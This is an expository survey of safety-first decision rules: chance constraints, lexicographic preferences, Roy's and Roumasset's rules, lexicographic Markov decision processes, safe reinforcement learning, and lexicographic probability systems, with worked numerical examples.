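Under a chance constraint, learning something can leave a person worse off. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which information has a negative expected value and perfect information is worse than partial information.

Free information can lower expected earnings when there is a limit on acceptable risk. For example, a factory earns 10 from a process that has a 3 per cent chance of breaching a safety limit, and 4 from a process that never breaches it. Its managers accept risks of up to 5 per cent, so they use the first process and earn 10. Now they get a free test that detects a third of the coming breaches and never gives a false alarm. The chance of an alarm is 1 per cent, and after one the first process is certain to breach the limit, so they have to switch to the second. Without an alarm the remaining risk is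 about 2 per cent, so they keep using the first process. Their expected earnings fall to 9.94. With a test that detects every breach, their expected earnings would be 9.82.

The tests prevent breaches, but a chance constraint assigns no value to reducing a risk that is already within the limit. In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by introducing a utility function. *Response to “Use of Sample Information”* objects that this produces a different problem, so examples such as Blau's remain valid.

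Free information cannot do this kind of harm under the filter. The probability of violation before a test is an average of the probabilities after each possible result. If the average is zero, each of those probabilities is zero, so no result can disqualify an acceptable option. Managers who tolerated no risk of violation would start with the second process and earn 4, and the perfect test would raise their expected earnings to 9.82.

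### Safety-first rules in economics

Economists have studied rules of this kind since A. D. Roy published "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" in *Econometrica* (1952). *Comment* (2009), a note on the safety-first principle, contrasts Harry Markowitz's investor, who maximises expected utility, with Roy's, who wants to survive economically and picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster.

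Like the cautious person's level 1 ranking, Roy's objective is an expected utility when taken alone. Continuity fails only when a second criterion, such as expected wealth, breaks ties.

Roy's investor does not need to know the whole distribution of returns. If a portfolio has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and disaster means wealth below d, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that for μ above d

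probability of disaster ≤ σ²/(μ - d)².

With a mean of 110, a standard deviation of 10 and a disaster level of 60, the probability of disaster is at most 0.04. The investor can choose the portfolio with the lowest bound. But the bound is zero only when the standard deviation is zero, so an investor who knows only the mean and standard deviation can never show that a risky portfolio meets a probability-one constraint.

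Later economists often turned safety first into a chance constraint. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, explains why this suits poor farmers badly. For them, disaster is an income too low to cover urgent debts and household needs. A family might then have to sell its water buffalo, without which it could not prepare the land and might lose the right to cultivate it. Farming is so risky that every available technique may violate the chance constraint, which then does not rank them.

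Roumasset proposes a rule called lexicographic safety first. Let F be the probability that a technique brings in less than the disaster level, E its expected profit and α the acceptable risk. The farmer compares the lists

(1 - max(α, F), E)

lexicographically. All techniques with a risk of α or less tie at the first level, so profit decides between them. If every technique is riskier than α, the safest one wins. Take α = 0.05 and three techniques with risks of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 and expected profits of 5, 8 and 12. The farmer chooses the second, whereas someone with a strict priority on safety would choose the first. If only the third were available alongside one with a risk of 0.20, the farmer would choose the third whatever the other's profit.

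This ranking is complete and transitive. It avoids the cycle that arises when a person disregards small differences in risk, because each technique has a single list and the limit applies to the risk itself. But for any α strictly between 0 and 1, it violates independence through the same dilution that affects the chance constraint. At α = 0, it becomes the lexicographic rule and satisfies independence.

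Roumasset's main argument for the rule is that a farmer can screen out unsafe techniques and then compare profits, whereas there is no known procedure by which he could maximise expected utility. The rule also separates risk from variability. Fertiliser makes profits more variable, but a family whose traditional crop often fails to meet its needs may be safer with a more variable crop that earns more on average. Applying the rule to rice growing in the Philippines, Roumasset rejects the common view that fear of loss kept farmers from using fertiliser.

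### Constraints, penalties and ranked objectives

Shakerinava and colleagues set the three approaches side by side as optimisation problems. If R(x) is the risk of an option x and C(x) its cost, they are:

- constraint: minimise C(x) subject to R(x) ≤ δ
- penalty: minimise C(x) + λR(x)
- lexicographic: minimise R(x), then C(x) among the options with the lowest R(x).

In their example, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The cost is the length of its path, and the risk is the share of the path inside the region. The lexicographic solution goes around the region. The constrained solution does too if δ is 0, but it cuts through part of the region if δ is positive. They show the penalty solution cutting through as well, though a large enough λ may keep the agent out.

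Arzac gives an example in which a constraint leads to a choice that no penalty would produce. An investor divides his wealth between two assets, and a final wealth below 0.5 counts as ruin. His best portfolio depends on the limit he sets.

| Limit on the probability of ruin | Share in first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | No acceptable portfolio | | |
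| 0.35 to just below 0.55 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.888 |
| 0.55 to just below 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.55 | 0.967 |
| 0.75 or more | All | 0.75 | 1.125 |

The filter rejects every portfolio here, and the lexicographic rule chooses the even split. According to a theorem of Markowitz that Arzac uses, an investor who accepts all four axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin must maximise expected wealth minus a fixed penalty m times that probability. Such an investor prefers the two-thirds portfolio to the even split only if m is below about 0.4, and to putting everything in the first asset only if m is above about 0.79, so no value of m makes him prefer it to both.

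This is because a coin toss between the other two portfolios has the same 0.55 probability of ruin but a higher expected wealth, about 1.006 compared with 0.967. A person with a chance constraint can therefore gain by randomising, as also happens in constrained decisions over time. Arzac concludes that anyone who accepts expected utility theory should look at the best portfolios for every limit and discard those that no penalty would select, rather than fix the limit in advance.

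Making the penalty infinite reproduces the filter. *Saute RL* (2022) uses such a penalty in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The method tracks the remaining safety budget and imposes an infinite cost once it runs out. Any policy with a finite expected cost must then stay within the budget with probability one. But if every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, every expected cost is infinite, and the method can't distinguish a policy with a one in a million chance of exceeding it from one with an even chance. Large finite costs usually produce a policy close to the right one, though the paper warns of settings where they do not.

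*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes a limit on the expected total cost from a requirement that the total stay within a budget with probability one. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses an intermediate requirement, that the total stay within the budget with probability at least 1 - δ. For example, a plan that costs 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 1. It meets an expected-cost limit of 1 and stays within a budget of 10 with probability 0.99, but it fails the probability-one requirement for that budget.

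A limit on expected cost can guarantee a chance constraint, although the two are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most 0.01. The converse fails because a journey with a 1 per cent chance of 100 unsafe steps, and otherwise none, has an expected number of 1. The two requirements are equivalent only when the limit is zero, since costs that are never negative average zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero.

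### Almost surely and in every possible case

Mathematicians say that an event with probability one happens "almost surely". With finitely many outcomes, we can remove those with probability zero, and an event that happens almost surely then happens in every remaining case. With infinitely many outcomes, an event can happen almost surely and still fail to happen in some possible cases. For example, a spun pointer may stop at any point on a dial, and each single point has probability zero, although the pointer always stops at one of them. If a disaster occurs only when the pointer stops at one particular point, there is almost surely no disaster, but one is possible.

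A spin with one fatal point gives disaster a probability of zero, as a harmless spin does, so the two are the same lottery and the cautious person must be indifferent between them. Someone who prefers the harmless spin has to describe her options by what happens in each case, not only by the probabilities of the outcomes.

*Optimality conditions in control problems with random state constraints* (2023) calls a constraint that must hold in every case "robust", and gives an example in which it is not equivalent to the almost-sure version. The two are equivalent under some fairly natural conditions. Suppose the amount by which a plan breaks the constraint varies continuously with the uncertain quantity, and the planner considers only cases for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. If one case breaks the constraint, then so do all cases close enough to it, and together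 these have positive probability. This argument doesn't apply to the fatal point on the dial, because the points near it are harmless.

If a system is safe at each step with probability one, it is also safe at every step of an infinite sequence with probability one, because the steps are countable. Small positive risks, by contrast, can add up over time. The guarantee can fail when there are uncountably many requirements. For example, a randomly spun pointer misses any point named in advance with probability one, but it must land on some point.

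*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) connects almost-sure safety with a positive chance of safety. Let V(x) be the probability that a system now in state x stays safe forever, and suppose V attains a positive maximum m at some state. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, with unsafe states counted as 0. No next state has a value above m, so the average can equal m only if the next state almost surely has value m too. A system that starts in a state with value m therefore almost surely remains in safe states with that value forever. So if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from any state, there are states from which that probability is one.

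### Evidence for a probability of exactly one

We might solve a problem with a probability-one constraint by starting with a chance constraint and raising the required probability toward one. *Numerical solution of an optimal control problem* (2023) shows that if the best plans converge as the required probability approaches one, their limit is the best plan under the probability-one constraint. Any plan that meets the probability-one constraint also meets each weaker one, so the best plans under the weaker constraints are at least as good as any such plan, and so is their limit.

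But the plans need not converge. Suppose a town wants the lowest barrier that will hold back the year's highest flood. In one model, the flood height is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3 metres. In another, it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Required probability | Barrier, uniform model (metres) | Barrier, normal model (metres) |
|---|---|---|
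| 0.95 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| 0.999 | 2.998 | 3.78 |
| 0.999999 | 2.999998 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 3 | No height is enough |

The choice of model changes the barrier's height by 5 centimetres when the required probability is 95 per cent, but determines whether any barrier is acceptable when it is exactly one. Yearly records could hardly show which model is right, because the answer depends on floods that almost never happen. The normal distribution, which Arzac calls the standard assumption in chance-constrained work on portfolios, is often used just for convenience, yet under a probability-one constraint it can rule out every option.

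Requiring probability one also creates a technical difficulty. *Optimality conditions in control problems with random state constraints* finds that the conditions that identify the best plan under a chance constraint do not carry over to probability one, even as a limit. Standard methods usually rely on a plan that meets the constraint with room to spare, which is impossible here because no probability exceeds one. If a separate inequality is written for each flood, such a plan exists in the uniform model, where a 3.5-metre barrier is higher than every flood.

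Data cannot establish a probability of exactly zero without further assumptions. If a device's true probability of violation were 0.003, engineers would still see no violations in 1,000 independent trials about 5 per cent of the time. With a million trials, the same is true of a probability of 3 in a million. A single violation, however, proves that the probability is not zero. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, develop a learning algorithm for almost-sure constraints that uses a damage signal, separate from the reward, to identify unsafe actions. They prove that certifying an action as safe under a given policy is equivalent to finding the probability of a forbidden transition.

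Strong prior confidence that violations are impossible does not reduce their probability to zero either. Suppose an engineer begins 50 per cent confident that a design makes violations impossible, and otherwise considers every probability of violation from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 1,000 trials without a violation, her confidence is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 per cent. But her probability of a violation on the next trial is still (1/1,002)², or about one in a million, so the filter rejects the design.

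The same happens with a proof that rests on a model. If she is 99 per cent sure of the model, and the device would fail once in a thousand uses if the model were wrong, her overall probability of failure is one in 100,000. A filter applied to her overall probabilities would discard almost every option. The lexicographic rule would still rank the options, but often by tiny differences in risk that depend on how much weight she gives to models she thinks are probably false. Each of those differences would override any gain at level 2.

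She can avoid this by applying the constraint inside the model, so that an option is acceptable if its probability of violation is zero given her assumptions. She then has to deal with her doubts about those assumptions separately. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* addresses the case where the distribution is unknown. The "PAC" in its title stands for "probably approximately correct", a kind of guarantee that allows for a stated chance that the sample was misleading. An engineer who counts that chance as part of the risk is again using a chance constraint.

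## Priorities in decisions over time

Many decisions come in a series, and an early choice can determine which risks a person faces later. The standard model of such a series is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and, for each state, a set of available actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A policy specifies what to do in each state. It is stationary if its instructions for each state don't change over time, and deterministic if it never chooses actions at random.

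In the usual version, each step also brings a reward, which is a single number, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. A reward t steps ahead usually counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

A policy and a starting state together determine the probability of every possible sequence of events. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery over sequences, and the axioms apply to it as they do to any other lottery.

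### Memoryless preferences

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) added a fifth axiom, memorylessness, to the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It requires that a shared first event never change the ranking of the lotteries that follow it. They showed that, under these five axioms, the utility of a sequence is a reward for its first event plus a multiple of the utility of the rest.

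In their 2025 paper with Oberman, they drop continuity and keep the other axioms. Shakerinava and colleagues are motivated by AI safety, where the first priority might be to keep an AI system inside a closed computing environment. Their formula has the same shape as before:

u(e followed by t) = r(e) + G(e)u(t).

Here u and r are lists with one entry per level, and G(e) is a square matrix in place of the discount factor. With two levels, the formula becomes

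u₁(e followed by t) = r₁(e) + G₁₁(e)u₁(t)

u₂(e followed by t) = r₂(e) + G₂₁(e)u₁(t) + G₂₂(e)u₂(t).

The matrix is lower triangular, so level 1 can affect level 2 but not the reverse. The diagonal entries G₁₁ and G₂₂ are positive and act as discount factors for levels 1 and 2.

The proof relies on how much two ranked lists of utilities can differ while representing the same preferences. Suppose that putting e in front of every sequence preserves the ranking. Then u(e followed by t), as a function of t, represents the same preferences as u(t), so the two lists can differ only by constants, positive scale factors and added multiples of the higher levels. The constants make up r(e), and the scale factors and multiples make up G(e). If all lotteries over what follows e are equally good, G(e) is zero. The argument assumes a finite number of levels, which requires a further axiom when there are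 infinitely many sequences.

### Rewards before a disaster

With a single disaster that has strict priority, the matrix has a simple form. G₁₁ is 1, G₂₂ is an ordinary discount factor γ(e), and the off-diagonal entry G₂₁ equals the reward r(e). For any event that does not end the sequence,

u₁(e followed by t) = u₁(t)

u₂(e followed by t) = (1 + u₁(t))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(t).

Since u₁ is minus the probability of disaster, 1 + u₁ is the probability of avoiding disaster. The off-diagonal entry therefore cancels the reward in every run that ends in disaster, even if the agent received it long before the disaster.

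This can change a decision. Suppose two plans each carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, with no discounting. The first plan brings a reward of 9.5 before the risk, and the second brings 10 after it, if the agent survives. The formula gives the first plan 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 at level 2 and the second 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent chooses the second. If the off-diagonal entry were zero, as earlier work typically assumed, the first plan would be worth the full 9.5 and the agent would choose it.

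The cancellation follows from the assumption of a single disaster. If a disaster after a reward were even slightly better than an immediate one, it would count as a safe outcome, and the Safety First axiom would make it infinitely better. So all runs that end in disaster must be equally bad. Someone who thinks a disaster is less bad after a good life needs the general formula with a different matrix.

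### Working backwards

Backward induction finds the best policy by starting with the last decision. Suppose a hiker has two days left and puts safety before enjoyment. Tomorrow she will set out from one of two camps, each with three routes.

| Camp | Route | Probability of safety | Enjoyment if safe | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ridge | 0.9 | 10 | (-0.1, 9) |
| North | Valley | 1 | 4 | (0, 4) |
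| North | Stay in camp | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| South | Cliff | 0.8 | 20 | (-0.2, 16) |
| South | Gully | 0.9 | 10 | (-0.1, 9) |
| South | Road | 0.9 | 4 | (-0.1, 3.6) |

At each camp, she keeps only the safest routes, then takes the most enjoyable of them. She takes the valley from the north camp and the gully from the south camp. The north camp is therefore worth (0, 4) and the south camp (-0.1, 9).

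Today she has three paths, all safe in themselves. The forest path gives an enjoyment of 1 and leads to the north camp, so its list is (0, 1 + 4) = (0, 5). The river path leads with equal probability to the north camp or to a lodge, where the trip ends with an enjoyment of 10, so its list is (0, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10) = (0, 7). The lake path gives an enjoyment of 6 and leads to the south camp, so its level 2 value is 0.9 × 6 + 9 = 14.4 and its list is (-0.1, 14.4). She discards the lake path because its level 1 value is lower than that of the other two, and she chooses the river path over the forest path because its level 2 value is higher.

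She never needs to consider complete two-day plans, because the list for each camp contains everything about tomorrow that matters today. An equation like this one, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it, is called a Bellman equation.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same method with a grid on which an agent makes four moves between neighbouring states. Leaving a green, red or blue state has a 0.1 probability of disaster, and the grey states give rewards. From the green state, the agent goes left because it is safer, despite a high reward on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the higher reward. When the number of moves is fixed, the state includes the number remaining.

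### One policy for every starting state

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it does not apply when there is none. Ordinary Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one still have a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite lexicographic processes also have such a policy if every diagonal entry of G(e) is below 1.

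The proof applies the ordinary result one level at a time. The best policies for level 1 are those that use only the best level 1 actions in each state. Removing the other actions leaves a smaller process in which every policy has the same level 1 value. The term G₂₁u₁ in the level 2 equation then has a fixed expected value, so it can be treated as part of the reward. This makes level 2 an ordinary problem with a single reward. The same step works for each further level.

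*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) had already proved a similar theorem for finite problems in which each criterion can be evaluated separately, which corresponds to a diagonal matrix. The newer proof also allows the off-diagonal entries that the safety case requires.

The discounting assumption excludes the safety case, because its level 1 discount factor is 1. The conclusion still holds there if level 2 is discounted. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of eventual disaster that any policy can achieve from state s, and suppose an agent always takes actions for which the average of m over the next states equals m(s). The probability of disaster within any finite number of steps is then at most m(s), so every such policy is as safe as possible. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

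Discounting level 1 would satisfy the theorem's assumption but change the priority. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain disaster after 100 steps would count about as much as a 37 per cent risk of immediate disaster, so the agent would prefer it to a 40 per cent risk of immediate disaster.

If the first priority is to reach a goal rather than avoid a disaster, there may be no best policy when the level 1 discount factor is 1. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait without penalty or reach the goal for certain with a penalty of 1, and that only the penalty is discounted, by a factor of 0.9 per step. Reaching the goal after t steps of waiting has the list (1, -0.9ᵗ), so it is always better to wait one step longer. But waiting forever has the list (0, 0), which is the worst of all.

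The problem disappears if the second priority is to arrive quickly. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-stage method that minimises the expected number of steps to a target among policies with the highest probability of reaching it. The paper also covers maximising average reward, conditional on staying safe, among policies with the highest probability of staying safe.

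### Why constraints can require randomisation

In a constrained Markov decision process, the decision-maker maximises one expected total while keeping others within stated limits. If a disaster ends the process, a limit on the expected number of disasters is a chance constraint.

Suppose the limit on risk is 0.05. A person chooses between modest, which has a level 2 value of 4 and no risk, and the gamble, which has a level 2 value of 9 and gives good with probability 0.9 and disaster with probability 0.1. Always taking the gamble breaks the limit. If she tosses a fair coin to decide, the risk is 0.05 and the value is 6.5, compared with 4 if she never gambles. No deterministic policy within the limit does as well. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives a similar case, in which an animal that must limit its risk of death may do best to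 forage only half the time.

The best policy can also depend on where the process starts. Suppose it starts one step earlier, in a state that leads to this choice with probability one half and otherwise ends safely with nothing gained. Always taking the gamble then has an overall risk of 0.05, so her best policy is to take it whenever the choice arises, without using the coin, even though the choice itself is the same as before.

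She may also be unable to stick to her plan. If she reaches the choice and recalculates the risk from there, it is 0.1, so she abandons the plan and tosses a coin. If the coin then selects the gamble, the risk ahead of her is 0.1 again, and if she recalculated she would toss once more. To follow the policy, she has to keep counting the risk from the original starting point, including dangers she has already escaped.

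A lexicographic agent chooses the modest action in all of these situations because its preferences satisfy independence, even though they violate continuity. If p is at least as good as q, independence implies that a mixture of the two cannot be better than p, so tossing a coin never helps. Independence also implies that the ranking of two actions in a state does not depend on how likely the agent was to reach that state or on what would have happened otherwise, so the same action is best wherever the agent starts.

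Shakerinava and colleagues also conclude that constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, whereas lexicographic ones violate only continuity. They cite a 2024 result by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup that a slightly weaker form of independence guarantees a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting point, at least when the process is tree-structured.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues, 2022) examines the hypothesis that the expected total of a single reward can express every goal. In one example, an agent chooses left or right twice and maximises one reward, subject to the expected value of a second reward not being negative. An even mixture of right-left and right-right meets this constraint and left-left does not, so the mixture is better. But when the mixture and left-left are each mixed equally with right-right, both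 meet the constraint and the ranking reverses. This violates independence in the same way that chance constraints do, because an option that fails the constraint can meet it once diluted with another.

Their example for continuity does not work as printed. They treat right-right as unacceptable, but the first example works only if it is acceptable. They also look for a tie between the best lottery and a mixture of the two worse ones, which continuity does not require. The claim is still correct, as the earlier example of a 5 per cent limit on risk shows.

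### Computing and learning policies

If the probabilities are known, an algorithm can follow the proof and solve one level at a time. Strict priorities are harder to use in reinforcement learning because the agent has to estimate values from experience. The second level matters only when options tie at the first, and estimated values hardly ever tie.

Suppose two actions each carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a program tries each of them 1,000 times in a simulator. It has only about a 3 per cent chance of recording the same number of disasters for both. Otherwise it concludes that one action is safer and chooses that one, whatever the rewards. The program therefore behaves as if it had no second priority, and its choice is a matter of luck.

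The first algorithms capped the first criterion to make ties more common. Gabor and colleagues describe an ass that stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. It should first eat enough to stay alive and then lose as few plates as possible. They count food only up to the level needed for survival, so all policies that provide enough food tie on the first criterion, and the number of thefts decides between them.

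Because the cap applies to an expected total, the ranking violates independence, as Roumasset's rule for farmers does. The cap also interferes with step-by-step calculation, since how much the ass still needs depends on what it has already eaten. Gabor and colleagues therefore impose the cap at every step, which gives a lower bound on the true value. Any policy that passes this test provides enough food, but the method may miss the best policy for the original problem.

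*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that researchers regarded the few earlier methods designed for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. In practice, these methods sometimes failed to reach the goal.

Another approach is to treat near ties as ties. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, optimise the objectives in order but allow each a stated amount of slack, δ. They consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. Their algorithm allows a loss of up to (1 - γ)δ at each step, where γ is the discount factor, so that the total discounted loss is at most δ. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, each action may fall short of the best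 by up to 0.1.

Wray and colleagues also let the order of priorities vary with the state. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. Using those roads comes first, with no slack, when the driver is tired, and travel time comes first otherwise. An event that tires the driver therefore changes the ranking of everything that follows, which violates memorylessness. They prove that their algorithm converges only under an added assumption, roughly that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

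In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and colleagues (2022) introduced learning algorithms with stronger guarantees. Some estimate the value of each action, and others adjust the policy directly. The paper proves that the algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies and tests their performance on larger problems.

A tolerance can help a learner identify which actions are truly tied. Suppose each estimated value is within h of the true one, and every inferior action is worse than the best by at least g. The estimates for tied actions can differ by as much as 2h, so the tolerance must be at least 2h. An inferior action may appear worse by only g - 2h, so the tolerance must be less than g - 2h. A suitable tolerance exists only if h is less than g/4.

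If the smallest real difference in risk, g, is 0.001, the estimates must therefore be accurate to within 0.00025. For a risk of about 10 per cent, just reducing the standard error to 0.00025 takes about 1.4 million trials of each action. The learner also doesn't know g in advance, so it cannot tell whether actions within its tolerance are really equally risky. If they aren't, it has given up a little safety for reward. Tolerances applied to one pair of options at a time can also produce cycles.

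Recent methods still use tolerances. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) solves the objectives in order and after each one keeps only the actions whose value is within a small slack of the best. Its first objective can be the largest cost at any single step rather than the total cost. The state must then include the largest cost so far, because a later cost affects this objective only if it is larger.

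*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier algorithms on practical grounds. Those that filter actions have to list all of them, which is impossible if an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. Others need thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, so users have to tune them repeatedly. The paper instead uses gradient projection, which adjusts the policy in small steps and uses the priorities to constrain the direction of each step. This method needs neither a list of actions nor hand-tuned thresholds, but the agent still has to estimate the directions from experience.

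*Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies a simpler learning problem, the lexicographic bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of options and the state never changes. It considers two aims together, identifying the best option and losing as little as possible on each objective while learning.

Some rewards described as "lexicographic" do not respect a strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a system to generate scientific ideas and scores them on a checklist of nine items, five of which are primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. As printed, this rule gives 5 to an idea that meets all the primary items, but 7 to one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones.

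## Ranked probabilities and games

A hierarchy can also rank likelihoods instead of outcomes. A person may have one ordinary utility function but several probability measures in order of priority, where the later measures cover events she considers possible but infinitely less likely.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a gambler who bets on a die. She expects it to land on a face, and thinks it infinitely less likely to land on an edge and infinitely less likely still to land on a corner.

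The cautious person chose between lotteries with known probabilities, whereas the gambler chooses between acts. An act specifies what she gets in each state. A state is one way the uncertainty may turn out, such as the die landing on a particular face. What she gets may itself be a lottery with known probabilities, but she has to supply the probabilities of the states herself.

A lexicographic probability system is a list (p₁, ..., p_K) of probability measures on a finite set of states. Each measure gives an act x an expected utility, always with the same utility function u:

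Uₖ(x) = the sum of pₖ(s)·u(x(s)) over all states s.

The person compares the lists (U₁, ..., U_K) lexicographically. The gambler has three measures.

| Measure | Each of 6 faces | Each of 12 edges | Each of 8 corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| p₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

Suppose her utility is the number of dollars she wins. One bet pays $1 if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. Both are worth 1/6 under p₁. Under p₂ the bet on face 1 is worth 0 and the other 1, so she takes the bet that includes the edges. But if the prize on face 1 rises by any amount, say to $1.01, that bet is worth more under p₁ and she takes it without considering the edges, so no prize on face 1 makes her indifferent between the two bets.

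### Continuity in each state

Her preferences between acts satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, where acts are mixed state by state, but they violate continuity. She prefers $1 on face 1 to $1 on any edge, and $1 on any edge to nothing. A mixture of the bet on face 1 with nothing, with weight a on the bet, is worth a/6 under p₁. She prefers this mixture to the bet on the edges for every positive a, and prefers the bet on the edges when a is 0, so no value of a makes her indifferent.

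Blume and colleagues replace continuity with a weaker axiom that applies to one state at a time. A person prefers act x to act y given an event S if she prefers x to y once both are changed to give the same results outside S. By independence, the choice of common results does not matter. Under the weaker axiom, if she prefers x to y and y to z given any single state, then given that state she also prefers some mixture of x and z to y, and prefers y to some other mixture of x and z.

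The gambler satisfies this axiom because, given any one state, an act is a lottery over money, and she ranks such lotteries by expected value. Continuity fails only when she compares gains in one state with gains in an infinitely less likely one.

The last two axioms require that she strictly prefer some act to another, and that she rank lotteries the same way given any state that matters to her at all. Blume and colleagues prove that the axioms hold if and only if a utility function and a lexicographic probability system represent her preferences. The system never needs more measures than there are states. The first measure is unique, but mixing earlier measures into a later one doesn't change the preferences.

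The proof begins with preferences given a single state, which satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A linear utility function therefore represents them, and the same function can be used in every state. An act then becomes a list of utilities, one per state. Hausner's theorem provides a ranked list of linear functions of these utilities, each of which gives every state a weight. Improving the result in one state never makes an act worse, so the weights can be made non-negative by adding multiples of functions higher in the list, and then rescaled to sum to one.

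Ranking probabilities leads to different behaviour from ranking utilities. Suppose the gambler gives disaster a utility of -1,000,000. She would still accept a bet that pays $1 if the die lands on a face and brings disaster if it lands on an edge, because the bet is worth 1 under p₁. A larger finite penalty would not change her choice. She would refuse $1 for a known 1 per cent chance of disaster but would accept that chance for a large enough sum, whereas the cautious person would not accept it for any sum.

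### Dominated acts and unexpected events

An act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It seems unreasonable to choose a weakly dominated act, but an expected utility maximiser may do so. If she assigns the edges zero probability, she is indifferent between no bet and a free bet that pays $1 on an edge.

A lexicographic probability system rules this out if every state has positive probability under at least one measure, because the dominating act is then at least as good at every level and strictly better at some level. Blume and colleagues guarantee these positive probabilities by strengthening the axiom about states so that she can't ignore any state.

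Giving every state an ordinary positive probability would also rule out dominated choices, but a large enough prize on an edge could then outweigh any prize on a face. Ordinary positive probabilities would also make the theory useless for games in which each player is certain what the other will do.

The ranked list also determines what a person believes after an unexpected event. The usual formula for the probability of T given S divides by the probability of S, so it fails when that probability is zero. With a ranked list, the person discards every measure that gives S probability zero and applies the usual formula to the others. If the gambler learns that the die has not landed on a face, she discards p₁. She then considers the twelve edges equally likely and each corner infinitely less likely than any edge.

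The measures may overlap, which complicates the idea of one event being infinitely more likely than another. Suppose a coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, with p₁ = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and p₂ = (1/2, 0, 1/2). One bet pays 2 on heads, and another pays 1 on heads and 1 on tails. They tie under p₁, but the first is better under p₂, where it is worth 1 and the second is worth 1/2. If the second bet also pays 2 on the edge, its value under p₂ rises to 3/2, so it becomes the better bet. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but a prize on the edge can still reverse a strict preference between bets on heads and tails.

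When the measures do not overlap, the list is equivalent to what Roger Myerson called a conditional probability system. This has a separate measure p(· | S) for every non-empty event S, which gives S a probability of one. If V is part of T and T is part of S, the measures must satisfy

p(V | S) = p(V | T) × p(T | S).

Blume and colleagues show how to construct the ranked list from the person's conditional beliefs. The first measure, p₁, is her beliefs given the set of all states, p₂ is her beliefs given the states to which p₁ gives probability zero, and so on. Conversely, her beliefs given a set of states S come from conditioning on S in the first measure that gives S positive probability.

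The two theories use the same probabilities but make different predictions. Myerson assumes a separate preference for each event, and each one fully satisfies continuity. Before the throw, someone with such preferences is indifferent between a free bet on an edge and no bet, whereas the gambler takes it.

Infinitesimals can again replace the list. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) describes the conversion, which multiplies the first measure by 1 - ε - ε², the second by ε and the third by ε². Each face of the die then has probability (1 - ε - ε²)/6, each edge ε/12 and each corner ε²/8, and the usual formula for conditional probability works for every event.

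### Structural preferences

A ranked list in which every state counts fixes the relative likelihood of any two events, however remote. A person may not have opinions this definite. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2026) allows her to leave some remote events unranked while still having beliefs about what follows if they happen.

In his example, a car manufacturer considers research into battery cars and fuel-cell cars in the early 2000s. The manufacturer is virtually certain that neither will work. If research costs it anything, it prefers to do none, however large the possible profits. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, it would rather investigate batteries than do nothing. It also knows what it would do if batteries turned out to work, because it has beliefs about fuel cells in that case. But it may be unable to say which technology is more promising.

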